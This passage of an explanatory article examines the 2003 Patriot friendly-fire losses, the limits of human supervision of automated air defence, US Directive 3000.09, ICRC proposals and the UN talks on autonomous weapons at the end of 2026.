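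The Army later upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, which leave too little time for a person to work through each step. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Patriot hit no friendly aircraft, though Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses. He says the Army came to trust the automatic mode too much, then reduced its crews' experience and training. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper on the dangers and urged caution, without success.

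### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, examined these losses in a wider review of Patriot's performance.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning from a mission on 22 March. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Patriot crews had no general role against aircraft in that war, but they could fire on such missiles in self-defence. They had 60 seconds to decide, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

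US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder on the Tornado and found that the crew had fired within the rules, believing they were defending themselves, according to Aviation Week's *Aerospace Daily & Defense Report*. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found other causes. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were so broad that a descending aircraft could meet them. The battery was missing communications equipment, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They had also learned in training to react quickly and trust the system.

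The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But a crew who think a missile is heading for their own radar have a strong reason not to wait.

After this loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while their computers stayed in automatic mode. Then a battery's system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to radar interference. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But in automatic mode a ready launcher would fire at once, and one launched an interceptor. The interceptor's own radar searched for the missile and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18.

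The standby rule was a human check that worked only if the officer knew which mode the batteries were in and remembered what a ready launcher would do in that mode. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews in both incidents had done what they were trained to do.

The Defense Science Board identified several weaknesses behind the losses. IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot, airborne radar and naval systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for each missile.

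Two losses in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in all, so nearly one in five was against a friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the losses had stayed the same, about one engagement in 450 would have been against a friendly aircraft. Automatic fire can therefore be defensible in a mass attack but reckless when there are many aircraft and few missiles, even if the software is equally accurate in both cases.

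The Defense Science Board judged eight of Patriot's nine missile interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. The Board also reported a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

A similar mistake occurred in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected safely. A Navy investigation published a year later found that the ship had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-ship missile.

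### Whether a supervisor is in control

US rules required "positive human control" over automated air defence, but Hawley says nobody had clearly defined it. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met as long as someone sat at the control station. He argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever formal authority the crew has.

A general who asked for help after the 2003 losses described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley attributes the problem as much to the crews' training as to complacency. They trained largely through rote drills, which taught them to carry out procedures quickly rather than to question whether a track made sense. Crews trained this way tend to fail in the same unfamiliar situations as the software.

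The automatic mode also gave the operator few points at which to influence an engagement, so supervision amounted to letting the computer run or stopping it.

After the second loss, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. That restored human approval, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to request it. Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles that needed intercepting.

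The Army has since added checks and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. In 2017, Hawley thought training was still too short and that crews moved to other jobs before becoming proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

Hawley's account draws on one system and his own part in its history, but the 1992 paper makes the account hard to dismiss as hindsight. A senior investigator told him the paper had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003. Hawley still supports automation against mass attacks, where a crew that checked every missile would be overwhelmed. He wants crews to work through difficult cases to learn when they can trust the system, though he admits he is no longer sure what adequate training would be.

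### The exception in US policy

The January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, the US military's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack, but most weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

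The directive exempts some defensive weapons from this extra review. They include systems that protect crewed bases, ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", in which missiles arrive very quickly or in large numbers. An operator must supervise the system, and it may target only equipment, not people. The directive's requirements for testing, training and compliance with the law of war still apply.

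Under the directive, supervision means an operator can intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. But the shortage of time that justifies the exemption also limits what a supervisor can do. In the earlier example, the operator on a ship facing a fast missile has 20 seconds to notice a wrong classification, understand it and stop the launch. Limiting targets to materiel would not have saved the aircrews in 2003 either, because Patriot's software had classified both aircraft as missiles.

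### The case for judging each attack

According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the main duties under the law of war are to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Many governments and humanitarian organisations argue that a person has to apply these rules to the circumstances of each attack.

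Their best argument concerns proportionality, which weighs the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Sensors might help estimate the harm, but the advantage depends on what the commander is trying to achieve at the time. A bridge may lose its military value within hours if the enemy has retreated across it. The law also requires attackers to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Someone who activates a weapon without knowing what, when or where it will strike is poorly placed to judge proportionality or to call off the attack.

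Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed prohibiting only autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't adequately predict. The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* quotes an ICRC official, Cordula Droege, as saying that the organisation wants "red lines that should never be crossed". For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would limit the types of target, the duration and area of use, the scale of the attack and the situations in which forces may use them, which might mean only where no civilians are present. People would also have to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

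These limits are meant to keep each use small enough that the person who activates the weapon can foresee what it will do. A warship's missile defence could probably operate within them, but a drone searching a town for fighters could not.

### The case for judging in advance

Others believe that a commander who sets suitable limits has already made the necessary judgement. All long-range weapons involve some delay between the decision to fire and its effect. A cruise missile may fly for an hour, and nobody can recall an artillery shell. A captain who switches on automatic missile defence in an empty stretch of sea has judged that anything approaching low and fast is a missile, much as one who approves each shot does.

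This view is most persuasive when the alternative is a hurried decision. Commanders planning a day ahead can consult lawyers, flight schedules and intelligence reports, whereas the Patriot crew had 60 seconds and a poor picture of the airspace. If good judgement takes time, deciding beforehand may improve the decision.

The wording of the US directive leaves room for this. Liu and Xu report that the United States has criticised the rival phrase "meaningful human control" as subjective and ambiguous. The campaign group Article 36 introduced that phrase in 2013, and it still has no universally accepted definition. Two governments could both endorse the phrase but disagree about whether a limit set the day before is enough.

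### The case from speed

A third view is that some attacks leave no choice but to delegate the decision to a machine. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues this from competition with enemies who don't wait for human approval. The case for delegation in missile defence doesn't depend on that competition, because the missile's arrival time limits how long an officer has to decide. If ten fast missiles approach the ship in the earlier example at once, an officer who takes five seconds to approve each shot has time to approve only four.

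The article also argues that adding a person doesn't necessarily make the system safer. A reviewer who can't check the computer's conclusion delays the response without changing the result. The author would slow the system or narrow its scope until a person can review its conclusions, or else admit that the decision is automatic. If it is automatic, responsibility would rest more heavily with those who designed, tested and authorised the system. The Straits Times column that discussed moral crumple zones likewise warned that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than clearly having none.

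People also misjudge context when they have more time. In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after it took off, killing 290 people. The ship's captain authorised the attack. The Navy's investigation found that crew members reported the airliner was descending towards the ship, although the ship's own computers had correctly recorded it climbing. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses this case and the Patriot losses to argue that flaws in how militaries buy and develop software contribute to accidents, so the crew's error may not be the whole explanation.

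Pressure to decide quickly can also come from an operator's own side. The Cipher Brief cites reports by the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call that operators of Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza, were under pressure to strike quickly and approved targets they could not properly check. The Israeli military disputed the outlets' account of how it used the system. If the reports are right, much of the pressure came from a demand for more strikes, and commanders could have reduced that demand.

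### Whether an advance judgement still holds

Supporters of advance judgement and the ICRC might accept many of the same limits for a warship at sea, but they disagree about how far those limits can be loosened before the original judgement no longer applies.

Suppose a commander activates a weapon because there are no civilians in an area, and civilians enter at random at a rate of n per square kilometre per hour. Over an area A and a time T, the chance that at least one has entered is

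1 − e^(−nAT)

If civilians enter a zone of 100 square kilometres about once every ten hours, n is 0.001. The chance that at least one enters is 0.8% over five minutes and 91% over a day. Making the zone four times as large raises the five-minute chance to 3.3%. Limits on area and duration therefore reinforce each other, and a judgement that is safe for minutes may be almost worthless by the next morning. The formula understates the risk when people move together, as refugees do when a town comes under attack.

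A limit on the type of target, such as a rule that allows fire only at ballistic missiles, can remain sound for months because almost nothing civilian flies like a ballistic missile. But the rule works only if the system classifies targets correctly. The F/A-18 was lost because the system detected a missile that wasn't there.

The Patriot losses also show that an advance judgement can be wrong from the start. Patriot's designers had intended its automatic mode for heavy missile attacks, but the Army used it in a sky full of friendly aircraft. Neither crew had time to correct that assumption during an engagement, but commanders could have done so in the days before. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and more operator control. A corridor is also an advance judgement, however, and a damaged aircraft may be unable to stay inside it.

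Supervision is more realistic at this slower level. Every few hours, a commander can review whether the expected attack, the air traffic and the enemy's behaviour still fit the limits, and switch modes if they don't. The operator can then concentrate on the few tracks that look odd. This still fails when the context changes within seconds, such as when someone surrenders.

### Recognising surrender, injury and civilians

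A missile can't surrender or be wounded, so a system that attacks only missiles avoids two of the hardest judgements. It may still have to account for where the debris will fall. Aircraft have people on board, and the law protects some of them. For example, it forbids attacks on a pilot who parachutes from an aircraft in distress but not on paratroopers as they descend. Both may look like a figure under a parachute, and only the events before the jump distinguish them.

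Machines can probably help most by recognising civilian aircraft. They can compare an aircraft's transponder signal, route and climb with published flight schedules in a fraction of a second. On the Vincennes, a crew member looked through the schedule and missed the airliner's flight. A computer might have found it, but could still fail if the airliner's transponder was broken or the airliner had left its route.

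Surrender is harder because it expresses an intention. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers waved white cloths at a drone that was directing an American battleship's guns, and the people watching the video understood that they were surrendering. An image model could learn to recognise white cloths and raised hands, but people also surrender by leaving a vehicle, dropping a weapon or shouting, and some pretend to surrender. Injury can also be hard to recognise. On a heat camera, an unconscious soldier may look much like a sniper lying still, yet the law protects only the unconscious soldier.

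Human judgement helps in such cases only if the operator has time to wait, look from another angle or contact someone closer to the scene. Operators often have that time in attacks on people, because delaying a drone strike usually puts nobody on their own side at immediate risk. The case for letting a machine act alone is therefore much stronger against an incoming missile than against a person on the ground, which supports the ICRC's decision to oppose autonomous weapons that target people.

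### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. At the 2021 review conference, resistance from Russia, the United States and others prevented restrictions, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. The American delegation said it preferred a legally non-binding text.

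In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding its legal form. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair said in a United Nations transcript. The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) reported that campaigners had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty.

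About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". Early on 21 November, the conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an agreement. The experts may recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

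The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution of a UN General Assembly committee in which 163 states called for negotiations. The conference president said the next two years would clarify which weapons the law of war can prohibit and which it can only regulate.

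Some observers and former military officials think states should consider negotiating outside the convention, where one country could not block the rest. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in the 1990s. A treaty made that way would not bind the major military powers that stayed out, though it might make their use of such weapons harder to justify.
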